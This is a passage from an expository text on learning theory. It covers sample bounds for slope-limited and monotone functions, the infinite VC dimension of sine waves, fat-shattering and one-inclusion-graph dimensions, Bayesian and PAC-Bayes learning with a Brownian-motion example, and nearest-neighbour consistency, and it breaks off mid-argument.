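A learner for this class can answer with the label of the closest example at or below the new temperature, or with 0 if there is none. With the m training inputs and the new input sorted as before, the answer is off by the target's value at the new input if that is the lowest of the m + 1 points, and otherwise by the rise from the point before it. These m + 1 possible errors add up to the target's value at the highest point, which is at most 1. Each point is equally likely to be the new one, so the expected error is at most 1/(m + 1), and nine examples bring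 it down to 0.1. The argument also works on the whole real line, since it doesn't depend on distances.

Bartlett and Long's bound gives the same number. When all inputs share one reference value, no non-decreasing function can be above it at one input and below it at a higher input. The dimension is therefore 1 at every margin, and γ can be arbitrarily small.

Both classes limit the total amount by which a function moves up and down, called its *total variation*, V. On the real line, a point's nearest neighbour is always next to it in sorted order, so the nearest-neighbour rule is off by at most the change across one neighbouring gap. At most two points use the same gap, so the expected error is at most 2V/(m + 1) for any function with total variation V, continuous or not. A function with slope limit L on the interval from 0 to 1 has V ≤ L, which gives the bound of 2L/(m + 1) again. A non-decreasing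 function with values between 0 and 1 has V ≤ 1.

This calculation does not use continuity. A row of 100,000 tents of height 1 is continuous and has a total variation of 200,000, while a function with a single jump from 0 to 1 has a total variation of 1. The botanist does not need continuity if she knows a limit on how much the function moves up and down in total, and continuity without such a limit does not help her.

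Non-decreasing functions also have infinite pseudo-dimension, as Kearns and Schapire point out. Their fat-shattering dimension at margin γ is 1/(2γ), rounded down. For such a function to be γ above the reference value at one point and γ below the reference value at the next, the second reference value must be at least 2γ higher than the first, which limits how many fit between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.1 the dimension is 5. The class also meets the condition that Hans Simon proved necessary for learning from exact labels. If it shatters a set using two functions that differ by at least η at every point, the gaps between their values must lie one above the other, so the set has at most 1/η points.

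Kearns and Schapire showed that the class is learnable even from yes/no outcomes. Their method sorts the examples, cuts them into blocks of equal size, and uses the share of yes outcomes in each block as its prediction there. The function rises by at most 1 in total, so it can rise by more than γ/2 in at most 2/γ blocks. If there are enough blocks, these blocks have a small total probability. In all other blocks the function is nearly constant, and the share of yes outcomes is a good estimate of its value. The same method, with small changes, works for functions that have a limited number of turning points.

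### More than one input

Slope limits become much less useful as the number of inputs grows. Suppose the botanist measures ten quantities instead of one, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the slope limit is still 10 in every direction. The opponent can use a grid of 11¹⁰ points, about 26 billion, and toss a coin for the target's value at each. The learner then needs more than 20 billion examples to reach an expected error of 0.1.

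## Sine waves with one unknown frequency

Suppose the botanist believes that sprouting rises and falls in a regular wave of unknown frequency. She lets time x run from 0 to 1 over a year and rescales the sprouting fraction to lie between −1 and 1. Her function class consists of the functions sin(ωx) for all ω > 0. Each function is analytic and determined by the single number ω, but the class is still too rich to learn.

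### One number can store any number of labels

We begin with the yes/no version, where the answer is yes if sin(ωx) is above 0. Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, presents an argument by E. Levin and J. S. Denker that these rules shatter the inputs 1/10, 1/100, 1/1000 and so on, however many one takes. To produce a given labelling, set

ω = π × (1 + Σ 10ⁱ), where the sum runs over every i for which the input 10⁻ⁱ should get a "no".

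If the labels on the first three inputs are no, yes, no, this gives ω = π(1 + 10 + 1000) = 1011π. The three sine values are sin(101.1π) < 0, sin(10.11π) > 0, and sin(1.011π) < 0.

The formula works because sin(πt) is positive when the whole part of t is even and negative when it is odd, as long as t is not a whole number. Multiplying 1011 by 10⁻ʲ moves the decimal point j places to the left, so the digit for the j-th input lands just before it. That digit is 1 for "no" and 0 for "yes". The other digits don't affect whether the whole part is even or odd, because those further left add a multiple of ten and those further right add a fraction.

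The VC dimension is therefore infinite, and no sample size is enough. Against a learner with 20 examples, the opponent spreads the distribution over the first 40 inputs and needs frequencies up to about 3.5 × 10⁴⁰.

The number of adjustable parameters therefore does not measure the strength of a bias. Cut-offs also have one parameter, but their VC dimension is 1, and the scoring rules with 1,000 weights have a VC dimension of at most 1,001. Sterkenburg contrasts the sine class with polynomials, whose VC dimension rises with their degree. A real-valued parameter has infinitely many digits, and the sine function can extract each of them.

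Burges adds that even this class cannot shatter some sets of four points. For example, no frequency gives the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 the labels yes, yes, no, yes. If the angle at the first input is θ, leaving out full turns, the others are 2θ, 3θ and 4θ. The first two labels put θ between 0° and 90°, and the third then requires θ to be above 60°. So 4θ lies between 240° and 360°, where the sine is negative, and the fourth label must be no. This does not help the learner, because the opponent chooses where the inputs lie.

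### A cap on the frequency

Suppose the botanist knows that no cycle is shorter than about 23 days, which means ω is at most 100. The slope of sin(ωx) is never steeper than ω, so 100 is a slope limit for the whole class. By the earlier bound for the nearest-neighbour rule, 1,000 examples bring the expected error down to at most 0.1.

Capping the frequency makes the yes/no version learnable too, because it leaves few possible labellings. As ω rises from 0 to 100, the answer at any one input changes at most 31 times, so d inputs can get at most 62d + 1 different labellings. Ten inputs can get at most 621, fewer than the 1,024 needed to shatter them, so the VC dimension is at most 9. Doubling the cap raises this bound by only about one.

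The cap on frequency works only if the inputs lie in a bounded range, because sin(ωx) depends only on the product ωx. A frequency of ω/1000 at input 1000x gives the same value as a frequency of ω at input x, so an opponent who may not raise the frequency can spread the inputs further apart instead.

### Two exact values

The botanist's labels are exact numbers, which carry more information than yes-or-no labels. Suppose the example distribution is continuous, so that no single input has positive probability. If her first example has the value 0.5 at x = 0.5, then ω must be 1.05, 5.24, 13.61, 17.80 or another number on an infinite list. The curves for two different frequencies meet only at isolated points, so the second input has probability zero of landing where the target meets any other curve on the list. Two exact examples therefore determine ω with probability 1, for any target and any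 continuous distribution. The rows of tents, by contrast, remained hard to learn even when the learner knew that the distribution was uniform.

The PAC definition also covers distributions that put all their weight on a few points, and exact values are not enough for learning under these distributions. Let the inputs be 1/p for different odd primes p, and let ω = 2πk for a whole number k. Then sin(2πk/p) depends only on the remainder when k is divided by p. By the Chinese remainder theorem, every combination of remainders for different primes occurs for some k.

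For example, 19 and 79 both leave remainder 1 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5. The two targets therefore agree exactly at 1/3, where they are 0.866, and at 1/5, where they are −0.951. Their remainders when divided by 7 are 5 and 2, so the targets differ at 1/7, where they are −0.975 and 0.975.

For every odd prime p, the remainder closest to p/4 gives a value of at least 0.866, and the opposite remainder gives the same value with a minus sign. If the learner gets m examples, the opponent spreads the distribution evenly over 2m odd primes and tosses a coin for each to choose between these two remainders. At an unseen prime, any guess is off by at least 0.866 on average. At least half the primes are unseen, so the expected error is at least 0.43, and the class is not PAC learnable even from exact labels. The class also fails the condition that Hans Simon proved necessary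 in 1997.

### Labels with a small error

Finding ω from two values requires unlimited precision. Harman, Kulkarni and Narayanan proved in *sin(ωx) Can Approximate Almost Every Finite Set of Samples* that for almost every finite set of inputs between 0 and 1, and any values between −1 and 1 at those inputs, some sine wave comes arbitrarily close to all the values. One of their proofs uses frequencies of the form 2π × 2ⁿ. Multiplying an input by 2ⁿ shifts its binary digits n places, and for randomly chosen inputs there is almost surely an n that gives every input the digit pattern needed to approximate its value.

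If the botanist rounds her labels to six decimals, the label of almost every new input could still be anything from −1 to 1, whatever she has seen. The opponent can pick ω at random from a very long range, which makes the angles ωx at any fixed number of random inputs behave almost like independent random angles. She then learns practically nothing about a new input from the rounded labels. Her best guess is 0, which is off by 2/π ≈ 0.64 on average. Under a uniform distribution, her error may stay at 0.64 even after a million rounded labels, although two exact labels would bring it to 0.

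### Values that encode the target

In some classes, exact values are enough for every distribution. One is the class whose finer digits encode the target, which Attias and colleagues took from Bartlett, Long and Williamson (1994), *Fat-Shattering and the Learnability of Real-Valued Functions*. In a version for the positive numbers, region j runs from j to j + 1, and each target has a list of bits b₀, b₁, b₂, … of which only finitely many are 1. In region j its value is

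¾ bⱼ + c, where c = ⅛ (b₀ + b₁/2 + b₂/4 + …).

The code c is always below 1/4, so each value is either below 1/4 or at least 3/4. For the bits 1, 0, 1, followed by zeros, c is 0.15625. A learner that receives this value in region 1 multiplies it by 8 to get 1.25, which is 1.01 in binary, and so recovers all the bits. The fat-shattering dimension is still infinite at every margin up to 1/4, because the functions can be high or low in any combination on any number of regions.

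Random errors in the labels hide the code. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the learner can average many labels to recover c approximately, but each further bit takes four times as many labels, and the fortieth takes about 2 × 10²³.

Bartlett and colleagues (full paper 1996) proved that this holds generally. Under suitable noise, a class of functions with values in a bounded range is learnable exactly when its fat-shattering dimension is finite at every margin. Noise is suitable, roughly, if the errors are independent, average zero and are spread smoothly enough to blur a value's fine digits. An error that is always +1 or −1 would not qualify, because a learner could still recover the exact value by reading the label 1.15625 as 0.15625 plus 1.

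If the dimension is finite, the sample averages are reliable for all functions at once. Noise with average zero adds the same constant to every function's expected squared error, so the function that best fits the noisy labels is probably close to the target.

Counting bits shows why an infinite dimension prevents learning. If a learner sees 1,000 labels with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 0.1, rounding the true values to six decimals before adding the noise would change its guess with a probability of at most about 0.2 per cent. The 1,000 rounded values contain at most 20,000 bits. If the class shatters 100,000 inputs with margin γ, the opponent can choose the target using 100,000 coin tosses, one for each input. The learner then guesses at least 24,000 of the tosses wrong on average, and each wrong guess means an error of at least γ at that input.

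Bartlett and colleagues also showed that, for noise such as normally distributed errors, the number of examples needed grows polynomially as the required accuracy increases if and only if the dimension grows polynomially as the margin γ shrinks. Functions with a known slope limit L meet this condition because their dimension is about L/(2γ).

The margin also matters in Haussler's setting, where the labels need not come from any function in the class. Suppose the class contains all functions with values between 0.4 and 0.6. It shatters sets of every size at margins up to 0.1 and none at larger margins. A learner that always answers 0.5 has an error within 0.1 of the best function's, and no learner can guarantee a smaller gap. Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Sensitive Shattering*, proved that the same relation holds for every bounded class. If the dimension is finite at every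 margin above γ, then for any ε > 0 a learner can get within γ + ε of the best function's error, and sample averages come within 2γ + ε of the true ones. If the dimension is infinite at some margin above γ, both guarantees fail when ε is small enough. Philip Long had already proved the part about learners in 2001. Aiyer and colleagues added the part about averages and reduced the sample size from about d/ε³ to about d/ε², where d is the dimension.

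The sine class has infinite dimension at every margin below 1, so with arbitrary labels no learner can guarantee more than one that always answers 0.

### A dimension for exact labels

The class with the code and the sine class both have infinite fat-shattering dimension, but only the first is learnable, so infinite fat-shattering dimension does not determine whether a class is learnable from exact labels. Attias and colleagues introduced a dimension in 2023 that does determine this, based on the one-inclusion graph. With real-valued labels, each edge of this graph becomes a group of all labellings of n inputs that agree everywhere except at one given input. A learner that knows the other n − 1 labels has to pick one member of the group as its prediction.

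Their dimension at scale γ is the largest n for which we can choose n inputs and a finite part of the graph so that every way of picking fails. A way of picking fails if, for some labelling in that part, its picks are off by more than γ at over a third of the inputs. A class is learnable from exact labels if and only if this dimension is finite at every scale.

Any two functions in the class with the code differ at every input, so with two or more inputs, each group has a single member. No pick can then be wrong, and the dimension is 1. For the sine class on n odd primes, the opponent's coin tosses give 2ⁿ labellings. Each group among them has two members with opposite values, so a pick that is right for one is wrong for the other. For every n, the average labelling therefore has wrong picks at half its inputs, which is more than a third.

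If a yes/no class can be learned, every learner that fits the examples succeeds. This is also not always true when the examples give exact values. In Natarajan's class, where any non-zero value identifies the target, the zero function is a good guess after a sample of zeros. A learner that returns another function in the class that is zero at every sampled input also fits the examples, but it may be wrong at every other input. Attias and colleagues therefore define a second dimension, which determines when every fitting learner succeeds. They consider their main dimension complicated and conjecture that a simpler one would do.

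*A Characterization of List Regression* (2024) extends both the fat-shattering dimension and the one-inclusion-graph dimension to learners that may give several guesses and are scored only on the closest. The sine class is still not learnable with two guesses, because for large primes the opponent can choose among three remainders that give values near −1, 0 and 1.

### Why one number is not enough

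The VC dimension is one number for every accuracy, while the fat-shattering dimension and the dimension of Attias and colleagues vary with the scale. Lechner and Ben-David (2024), in *Inherent limitations of dimensions for characterizing learnability of distribution classes*, proved that no single number can replace these scale-dependent dimensions for real-valued functions, whether or not the labels are exact.

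Their proof uses learnable classes that need extremely many examples. For each k = 1, 2, 3, …, such a class contains every function that equals 1/k on some subset of the whole numbers from 1 to 2nₖ and is 0 elsewhere. The class is learnable because, for any ε, all but finitely many of these functions are within ε/2 of zero everywhere. But by the no-free-lunch theorem, learning to an accuracy finer than 1/(8k) takes more than nₖ examples, and nₖ can grow arbitrarily fast.

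Suppose a dimension took the values 1, 2, 3, …, and each value had a formula for a sufficient number of examples. Choose each nₖ larger than the numbers that the first k formulas give for an accuracy just finer than 1/(8k). The resulting class is learnable, so it has some dimension d. But for every k ≥ d, learning it to that accuracy takes more examples than the d-th formula gives, so no such dimension exists.

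A second theorem rules out a looser kind of test, which only separates learnable from unlearnable classes. For yes/no functions, 2ᵈ functions are enough to prove that a class shatters d inputs, and a class is unlearnable exactly when such evidence exists for every d. Lechner and Ben-David showed that no list of conditions with finite evidence works this way for real-valued functions.

For each k, the functions that equal 1/k on a finite set of whole numbers and 0 elsewhere form an unlearnable class, which would have to meet every condition on the list. From the k-th class, take finitely many functions that are enough to meet the k-th condition. Together, these functions meet every condition on the list. But for any ε > 0, only finitely many of them exceed ε anywhere, so they form a learnable class.

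Lechner and Ben-David note that their theorems still allow a separate condition for each accuracy, such as a finite fat-shattering dimension at each margin.

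## Continuous functions drawn from a known probability distribution

The learnable classes so far exclude some functions, such as curves that are too steep or waves that oscillate too fast. Prior information can also be a probability distribution over the possible targets, one that need not exclude any continuous function. Statisticians call this distribution a *prior* and methods that update it with data *Bayesian*.

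### Brownian motion

Suppose the botanist leaves a moisture sensor in the ground for a day, and its zero point drifts. The manufacturer has tested thousands of these sensors and found that the drift consists of tiny, independent random movements. The usual model for such drift is *Brownian motion*. Let W(t) be the drift at time t, where t runs from 0 to 1 over the day. Cook's *Interpolating Brownian motion* defines the process by requiring that W(0) = 0, that the change from time s to time t is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance t − s, and that changes over separate periods are independent. Bell's *Wiener measure and Donsker's theorem* proves that exactly one probability distribution over continuous functions has these properties. Under this distribution, the drift has a positive probability of staying within any given tolerance of any continuous function that starts at 0 for the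 whole day, so no such function is ruled out.

The botanist checks the drift at m equally spaced times, 1/m, 2/m, …, 1, and joins the results with straight lines. To find her error, take a gap of length h between two readings and a moment at time s into the gap. Let U be the change from the start of the gap to that moment, and V the change from then to the end. The true value differs from the straight line by

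U − (s/h)(U + V) = ((h − s)/h) U − (s/h) V.

Since U and V are independent with variances s and h − s, this difference has mean 0 and variance s(h − s)/h. Its average over the gap is

(1/h) ∫₀ʰ s(h − s)/h ds = h/6.

With h = 1/m, the mean squared error is 1/(6m), or about 0.0017 for m = 100. The average absolute difference, the measure of error used so far, is about 0.313/√m, or 0.031 for 100 readings. Ten readings are enough for an expected error below 0.1.

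No other method does better with the same readings. The curve's difference from the straight line is independent of all the readings and equally likely to be positive or negative, so the readings give no reason to guess higher or lower. *On the expected uniform error of Brownian motion* attributes a similar result to Klaus Ritter for the largest error anywhere on the curve. However, a straight line is not a typical Brownian path. Cook notes that a simulation of Brownian motion should not fill in a midpoint with the average of its neighbours, because successive changes would then no longer be independent.

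If the botanist takes her readings at random times, some gaps between readings are longer than others, and the mean squared error becomes (m + 3)/(3(m + 1)(m + 2)). For m = 100 that is 0.0033, twice the error with equal spacing.

None of the earlier positive results covers Brownian paths. The absolute changes between m readings of a path add up to about √(2m/π) on average, which is about 8 for a hundred readings and 80 for ten thousand. This sum keeps growing with m, so Brownian paths have infinite total variation and no bound on their slope.

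In the worst case the same hundred readings guarantee nothing, because the drift could be zero at every reading and rise to a peak between readings. If the peaks have height 1, the drift must change by 1 within 0.005 of a day on each side of a peak. Under Brownian motion, the change over that period has a standard deviation of 0.07, so a change that large has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁵, and the drift would need two hundred of them.

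### Learning with prior information

Campi and Vidyasagar (2001), in *Learning With Prior Information*, turned this kind of guarantee into a general definition for classes of functions with values between 0 and 1, where the example distribution D and a prior over the class are both known. A class is *learnable with prior information* if, for every ε > 0, some learner's probability of having an error above ε goes to zero as the number of examples grows. This probability is over the random choice of both the target and the examples. Ordinary PAC learning with a known distribution requires the probability of such an error to go to zero uniformly over all targets.

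Campi and Vidyasagar prove that any *dispersable* class can be learned and that, for yes/no functions, dispersability is also necessary. A class is dispersable if one can divide it into enough pieces, and choose one function to represent each, to make the average distance between a random target and the representative of its piece as small as one likes. The learner returns the representative with the smallest average error on the examples. It can use more pieces as the sample grows, provided that their number grows more slowly than exponentially.

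An example is the class of functions f₁, f₂, f₃, …, where fᵢ(x) is the i-th binary digit of x and x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Any two of these functions disagree on half of all inputs, so no finite set of functions is close to all of them, and the class is not PAC learnable even though the distribution of x is known. If the target is drawn at random, with fᵢ chosen with probability 2⁻ⁱ, the first ten functions have a total probability of 1,023/1,024. If the target is among them, fourteen examples rule out the other nine with probability above 0.999, so a learner that considers only these ten functions succeeds with probability above 0.998.

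That figure is an average over targets. If the target is f₁₁ or any later function, this learner always returns a function with an error of 1/2. Campi and Vidyasagar stress that their definition allows no statement about the probability of success for any single target.

Their main result is that, for every example distribution and every prior, the class of all measurable functions from a Euclidean space to the numbers between 0 and 1 is learnable with prior information. Measurability is a technical condition that practically every function of interest meets, so the class contains far more than the continuous functions. The proof uses a countable list of functions that includes arbitrarily close approximations to every function in the class. On the real line, the list can consist of step functions with finitely many steps at rational positions and heights. Since every target is close to some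 function on the list, the probability that a random target is close to one of the first k functions goes to 1 as k grows, so the learner needs only a finite part of the list.

This does not contradict the impossibility results, because the number of examples needed depends on the prior. Choosing a row of tents by coin tosses also defines a prior, and any given number of examples is too small if the row has enough cells.

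Campi and Vidyasagar also consider the case where the example distribution is unknown and may depend on the target. For yes/no functions, their proof shows that a class is then learnable exactly when, for every η > 0, some subset of it has prior probability at least 1 − η and finite VC dimension. The botanist's rules with any number of temperature ranges can meet this condition. If a rule has n ranges with probability 2⁻ⁿ, it has at most seven with probability above 0.99. Rules with at most seven ranges have VC dimension 14, so by the general bound of 1989 about 7,900 examples are enough to learn them with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. The total probability of failure, including the chance that the rule has more than seven ranges, is below 0.02.

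Campi and Vidyasagar suggested that their own definition may be too mild because almost every class satisfies it. They called for a notion of learnability between theirs and the PAC definition.

### Error and information

A prior also makes it possible to measure how much information each label gives. *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory* (Haussler, Kearns and Schapire, 1994) studies yes/no functions drawn from a known prior. The learner predicts the label of each new input and then sees the correct answer.

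Suppose that, among the functions that fit all labels so far, those that answer yes on the next input have a share p of the remaining probability. The *Bayes algorithm* gives the more probable answer and is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). No method does better on average. The *Gibbs algorithm* picks one of the fitting functions at random, according to its probability, and is wrong with probability 2p(1 − p). The label itself carries on average

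H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. For p = 0.9, the Bayes algorithm is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the Gibbs algorithm 18 per cent, and the label carries 0.47 bits. For every p,

min(p, 1 − p) ≤ 2p(1 − p) ≤ H(p)/2,

so a learner can only make many mistakes while the labels teach it a lot. If coin tosses decide the labels of the botanist's twenty jars, every new label carries a full bit and every prediction is wrong half the time, as in the no-free-lunch theorem.

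The information from successive labels adds up, and the total from m labels is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of labellings the class can produce. Cut-offs can label a thousand temperatures in 1,001 ways, so the labels carry less than ten bits in total. Both algorithms therefore make fewer than five mistakes on average in a thousand predictions, whatever the prior.

The number of labellings is at most (em/d)ᵈ, where d is the VC dimension. For rules with at most two temperature ranges, d is 4, and the expected number of mistakes in a thousand predictions is at most 19. For the m-th prediction, the Bayes algorithm has an error of at most d/m and the Gibbs algorithm at most 2d/m. The bound for the Bayes algorithm holds because the one-inclusion graph method has an error of at most d/m for every target, and no method has a smaller average error than the Bayes algorithm.

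These bounds can be within a small factor of the actual errors. *Estimating Average-Case Learning Curves Using Bayesian, Statistical Physics and VC Dimension Methods*, by Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, analyzes a case in which a plane through the origin separates inputs labeled yes from inputs labeled no in a space of d dimensions, with both the plane and the inputs chosen uniformly. Under assumptions common in statistical physics, the errors for large m and d are about 0.44d/m and 0.62d/m, so the general bounds are too high by factors of about 2.3 and 3.2.

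### The dispute over worst cases

Many practitioners found the PAC bounds much too pessimistic. In *A Critique of the Valiant Model* (1989), Buntine objected that the bounds don't depend on which examples the learner received, are based only on the worst function that fits, and leave no room for preferences among functions.

He illustrated the first objection with a steel plant that decides from six yes/no attributes whether a product needs annealing. There are 64 possible products and 2⁶⁴ possible rules. With 200 examples and 90 per cent confidence, the finite-class formula limits the error to 0.23. But if only four of the 64 products are missing from the sample, an error of around 4/64, or 0.06, is more realistic. If all 200 examples were the same product, the estimate should be higher.

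His example for the second objection was a carton of 200 apples, at most three of which are bad. In the worst case the apple chosen is bad, but one picked at random is good with probability at least 98.5 per cent. Preferences also matter. Someone who suspects that most attributes are irrelevant will look for a short rule, and a bound that treats all rules that fit the data alike does not take this preference into account.

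Buntine proposed a Bayesian estimate that uses the actual sample. In 24 simulated cases it usually lay just above the largest error of any fitting rule but was occasionally too low. It also needs a prior over example distributions. He conceded that ignoring the sample is acceptable when one is still deciding how many examples to collect, and he left open how to choose that number with his own method.

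Haussler acknowledged these complaints and another common one, that real data rarely have error-free labels and a well-defined target. Some early experiments found that d/m predicted the error of neural networks on synthetic data rather well, though it was often too high for natural data. But he warned that results for one assumed distribution may be unreliable if the real one differs slightly, and he thought nothing could replace the security of a bound that holds for all distributions.

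Aaronson defends the worst case more bluntly, asking "why should you assume some particular prior distribution?" when the whole problem is that you don't know the true hypothesis. PAC learning assumes a probability distribution over the data instead of over hypotheses, and the learner doesn't need to know the data distribution.

This is a good reason to avoid an arbitrary prior, but choosing a function class requires an assumption too. Aaronson says that we never treat all conceivable hypotheses equally and always restrict ourselves to a tiny, fairly simple subset. A class only separates possible targets from impossible ones, while a prior also assigns probabilities to the possible ones, which requires more knowledge. The botanist has that knowledge about her sensor from the manufacturer's tests, but not about a plant that nobody has studied.

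### What a wrong prior costs

Suppose the sensor drifts three times as much as the manufacturer claims. The straight lines are still the best guess, but with a hundred readings the mean squared error is nine times as high, 0.015 instead of 0.0017. If the botanist wants a mean squared error of 0.001, she will plan for 167 readings when she needs 1,500. She can detect this mistake, because the changes between her readings will be three times as large as expected.

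Other mistakes cannot be detected from the readings. Suppose a nearby pump adds a disturbance of sin(200πt) to the drift, exactly a hundred cycles a day. The disturbance is zero at each of her hundred equally spaced readings, so her data are the same as an undisturbed sensor would give. The mean squared error is now 0.502, about three hundred times what she expects. Taking readings at random times would probably have revealed the problem, because readings close together would have differed far too much.

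A prior can also overstate the uncertainty. If the true drift is the smooth curve t², the straight lines are off by only 0.000025 in the middle of each gap, but the Brownian prior gives a standard deviation of 0.05 there. One remedy is to estimate the scale of the prior from the data. *Comparing Scale Parameter Estimators for Gaussian Process Interpolation with the Brownian Motion* (2023) compares two ways to do this. Maximum likelihood chooses the scale that makes the readings most probable, while cross-validation predicts each reading from the others and sets the scale so that the expected errors match the actual ones on average. Both can adapt to functions of different smoothness, but cross-validation adapts to a wider range. For t² and a hundred readings, maximum likelihood reduces the standard deviation from 0.05 to about 0.006, and cross-validation reduces it to 0.001, which is still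 forty times the actual error.

For yes/no functions with a finite VC dimension, a wrong prior does much less harm. Haussler and colleagues show that the Gibbs algorithm's expected number of mistakes is at most 0.69 times the sum, in bits, of the information in the labels under the true prior and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the assumed prior is from the true one. If the assumed prior gives every labelling at least a thousandth of its true probability, the divergence is at most ten bits and adds at most seven mistakes to the bound, however long learning continues.

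Even if the assumed prior has no such relation to the true one, the error after m examples is at most about (d/m) ln(m/d) for large m, as long as the prior gives every possible labelling some probability. For d = 4 and m = 1,000 this is about 0.022, compared with a bound of 0.008 for the correct prior. A wrong prior does limited harm here because the VC dimension is small. For the class of all continuous functions, the harm has no such limit, because only the prior favours one curve over another between the readings.

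### PAC-Bayes bounds

*PAC-Bayesian* bounds, which David McAllester developed in the late 1990s, use a prior to express preferences but hold for every single target. The simplest version is for a countable class of yes/no functions. The proof for finite classes allows each bad function the same small probability of fitting by luck. If one instead allows each function h a share of δ in proportion to its prior probability P(h), then with probability at least 1 − δ every function h that fits all m examples has

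error(h) ≤ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/m.

Suppose the learner assigns probability 2⁻ⁱ to each function fᵢ in the class of binary digits and returns the first function that fits the examples. With δ = 0.05, the bound guarantees an error of at most 0.1 after 65 examples if the target is f₅, and after 377 if it is f₅₀. A learner that considered only the first ten functions would never find f₅₀. The bound holds even if the target was not drawn from the prior, though a badly chosen prior makes it weak. Priors based on program length give bounds of the same kind for computable functions.

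McAllester extended the result from single functions to sets of functions, so that it also covers uncountable classes. Campi and Vidyasagar point out that, because the bound depends on the function the learner chooses, one cannot calculate in advance how many examples the learner needs to reach a given accuracy.

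## The nearest-neighbour rule: learning any continuous function eventually

For any fixed continuous target with values between 0 and 1, and any fixed example distribution, the expected error of the nearest-neighbour rule goes to zero as the number of examples grows. The rule needs no limit on the target's slope and no prior, but no single sample size is enough for all continuous functions.

### Why the error goes to zero

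The proof relies on the fact, published by Thomas Cover and Peter Hart in 1967, that the distance from a new input to its nearest example shrinks to zero as the number of examples, m, grows. If every interval around a new temperature x has positive probability, then the interval from x − r to x + r has some probability p > 0, and all m examples miss it with probability (1 − p)ᵐ, which goes to zero. This is true for every r > 0, so the nearest example comes arbitrarily close to x. Some inputs may lie in an interval of probability zero, but together they have probability zero, because countably many such intervals with rational end points cover them all.

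Because the target is continuous, for any tolerance η there is a distance r within which it stays within η of f(x), so the expected miss at x is at most η + (1 − p)ᵐ. The expected miss therefore goes to zero at almost every x as m grows. Since it never exceeds 1, its average over x also goes to zero, and so does the probability that the error exceeds any given ε.

In the earlier row of 100,000 tents, the slopes are 200,000. With uniformly distributed inputs, the nearest of m examples is on average about 1/(2m) away, so the expected error is at most about 100,000/m. After ten million examples this bound is about 0.01, although the rule uses no information about the cells or the shape of the tents.

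### Jumps and noisy labels

The rule also learns targets that jump, provided the labels are exact. On a line, a point can be the nearest neighbour of at most two others, one on each side. If the rule breaks ties at random, the same symmetry between training and test inputs as before implies that the average of any non-negative function at the nearest neighbour is at most twice its average at a new input. Suppose a continuous function differs from the target by τ on average. Replacing the target with this function changes the value at the new input by τ on average, and the value at its nearest neighbour by at most 2τ. The limit of the error is therefore at most 3τ, and τ can be arbitrarily small. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, used this step in any number of dimensions, with a constant that depends on the dimension in place of 2.

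Noisy labels cause a different problem. Suppose the botanist plants a single seed in each patch, and 70 per cent of seeds sprout at every temperature. The best prediction for a new seed is always "yes", which is wrong 30 per cent of the time. The nearest-neighbour rule copies the result of one other seed and is wrong whenever the two results differ, which happens 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 per cent of the time, however many seeds she plants. Cover and Hart proved that, as the number of examples grows without bound, the rule's error rate is at most twice that of the best possible prediction.

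The remedy is to average the labels of the k nearest examples and let k grow. In 1977 Charles Stone proved that this works for every distribution of inputs and labels in which the labels have a finite mean square. Györfi, Pestov and colleagues (2026), in *On k-nearest-neighbor regression in metric spaces*, state his theorem for any rule that predicts a weighted average of the labels, under three conditions:

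- The total weight on examples beyond any fixed distance goes to zero. For the k nearest neighbours this is true if k/m goes to zero.
- The largest single weight goes to zero, so that the noise averages out. Here that weight is 1/k, so k must grow without bound.
- The average of any non-negative function over the chosen examples is, in expectation, at most a constant times its ordinary average. On a line the constant is again 2, because a point can be among the k nearest of at most k others on each side.

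Setting k to the square root of m meets all three conditions. With 10,000 seeds the botanist would average 100 results, and the noise in her estimate would have a standard deviation of about 0.046.

### Three kinds of guarantee

In the impossibility theorem, the opponent chooses the target knowing the sample size, whereas Cover, Hart and Stone fix the target and the distribution before the sample size. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) also describes an intermediate case, in which the sample size may depend on the target but must work for every distribution.

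| The sample size may depend on | Name | Continuous functions on the interval from 0 to 1 | Continuous functions on the whole line |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε and δ | PAC learnable | no | no |
| ε, δ and the target | nonuniformly learnable | yes | no |
| ε, δ, the target and the distribution | universally consistent | yes | yes |

Gyora Benedek and Alon Itai introduced nonuniform learnability, assuming exact labels. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's version also allows noisy labels and requires the learner's error to be within ε of the target's.

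### On a bounded interval

Let f be a continuous function on [0, 1] with values between 0 and 1. For any η > 0, there is a whole number k such that f changes by at most η between any two inputs at most 1/k apart. We divide the interval into k cells of width 1/k. If a new input's cell contains an example, the nearest example is at most 1/k away, so the rule is off by at most η. If the cell is empty, the rule is off by at most 1.

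The remaining step is to limit the probability of landing in an empty cell. Cell i, with probability pᵢ, is empty after m examples with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵐ, so the expected total probability of the empty cells is

Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ᵐ ≤ Σ pᵢ e^(−mpᵢ) ≤ k/(em).

The last step holds because t × e^(−mt) is largest at t = 1/m, where it equals 1/(em). Therefore

expected error ≤ η + k/(em),

whatever the distribution. The number k depends on the target, and the learner does not need to know it. To limit the probability of an error above ε to δ, it is enough to bring this bound down to εδ.

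This covers functions that no earlier bound does, such as f(x) = ½ + ½ x sin(1/x), with f(0) = ½. This function oscillates infinitely often near 0, its slope is unbounded, and its total variation is infinite. But it changes by less than 0.05 between inputs at most 1/500 apart, so about 3,700 examples bring the expected error below 0.1 for every distribution.

### On the whole line

Suppose some learner did the same for all continuous functions on the real line with values between 0 and 1. Then every target f would have a number m(f) such that, with m(f) or more examples from any distribution, the learner's error is at most 0.1 with probability at least 0.9. Let Hₙ be the set of targets for which m(f) is at most n. Every target belongs to Hₙ for some n.

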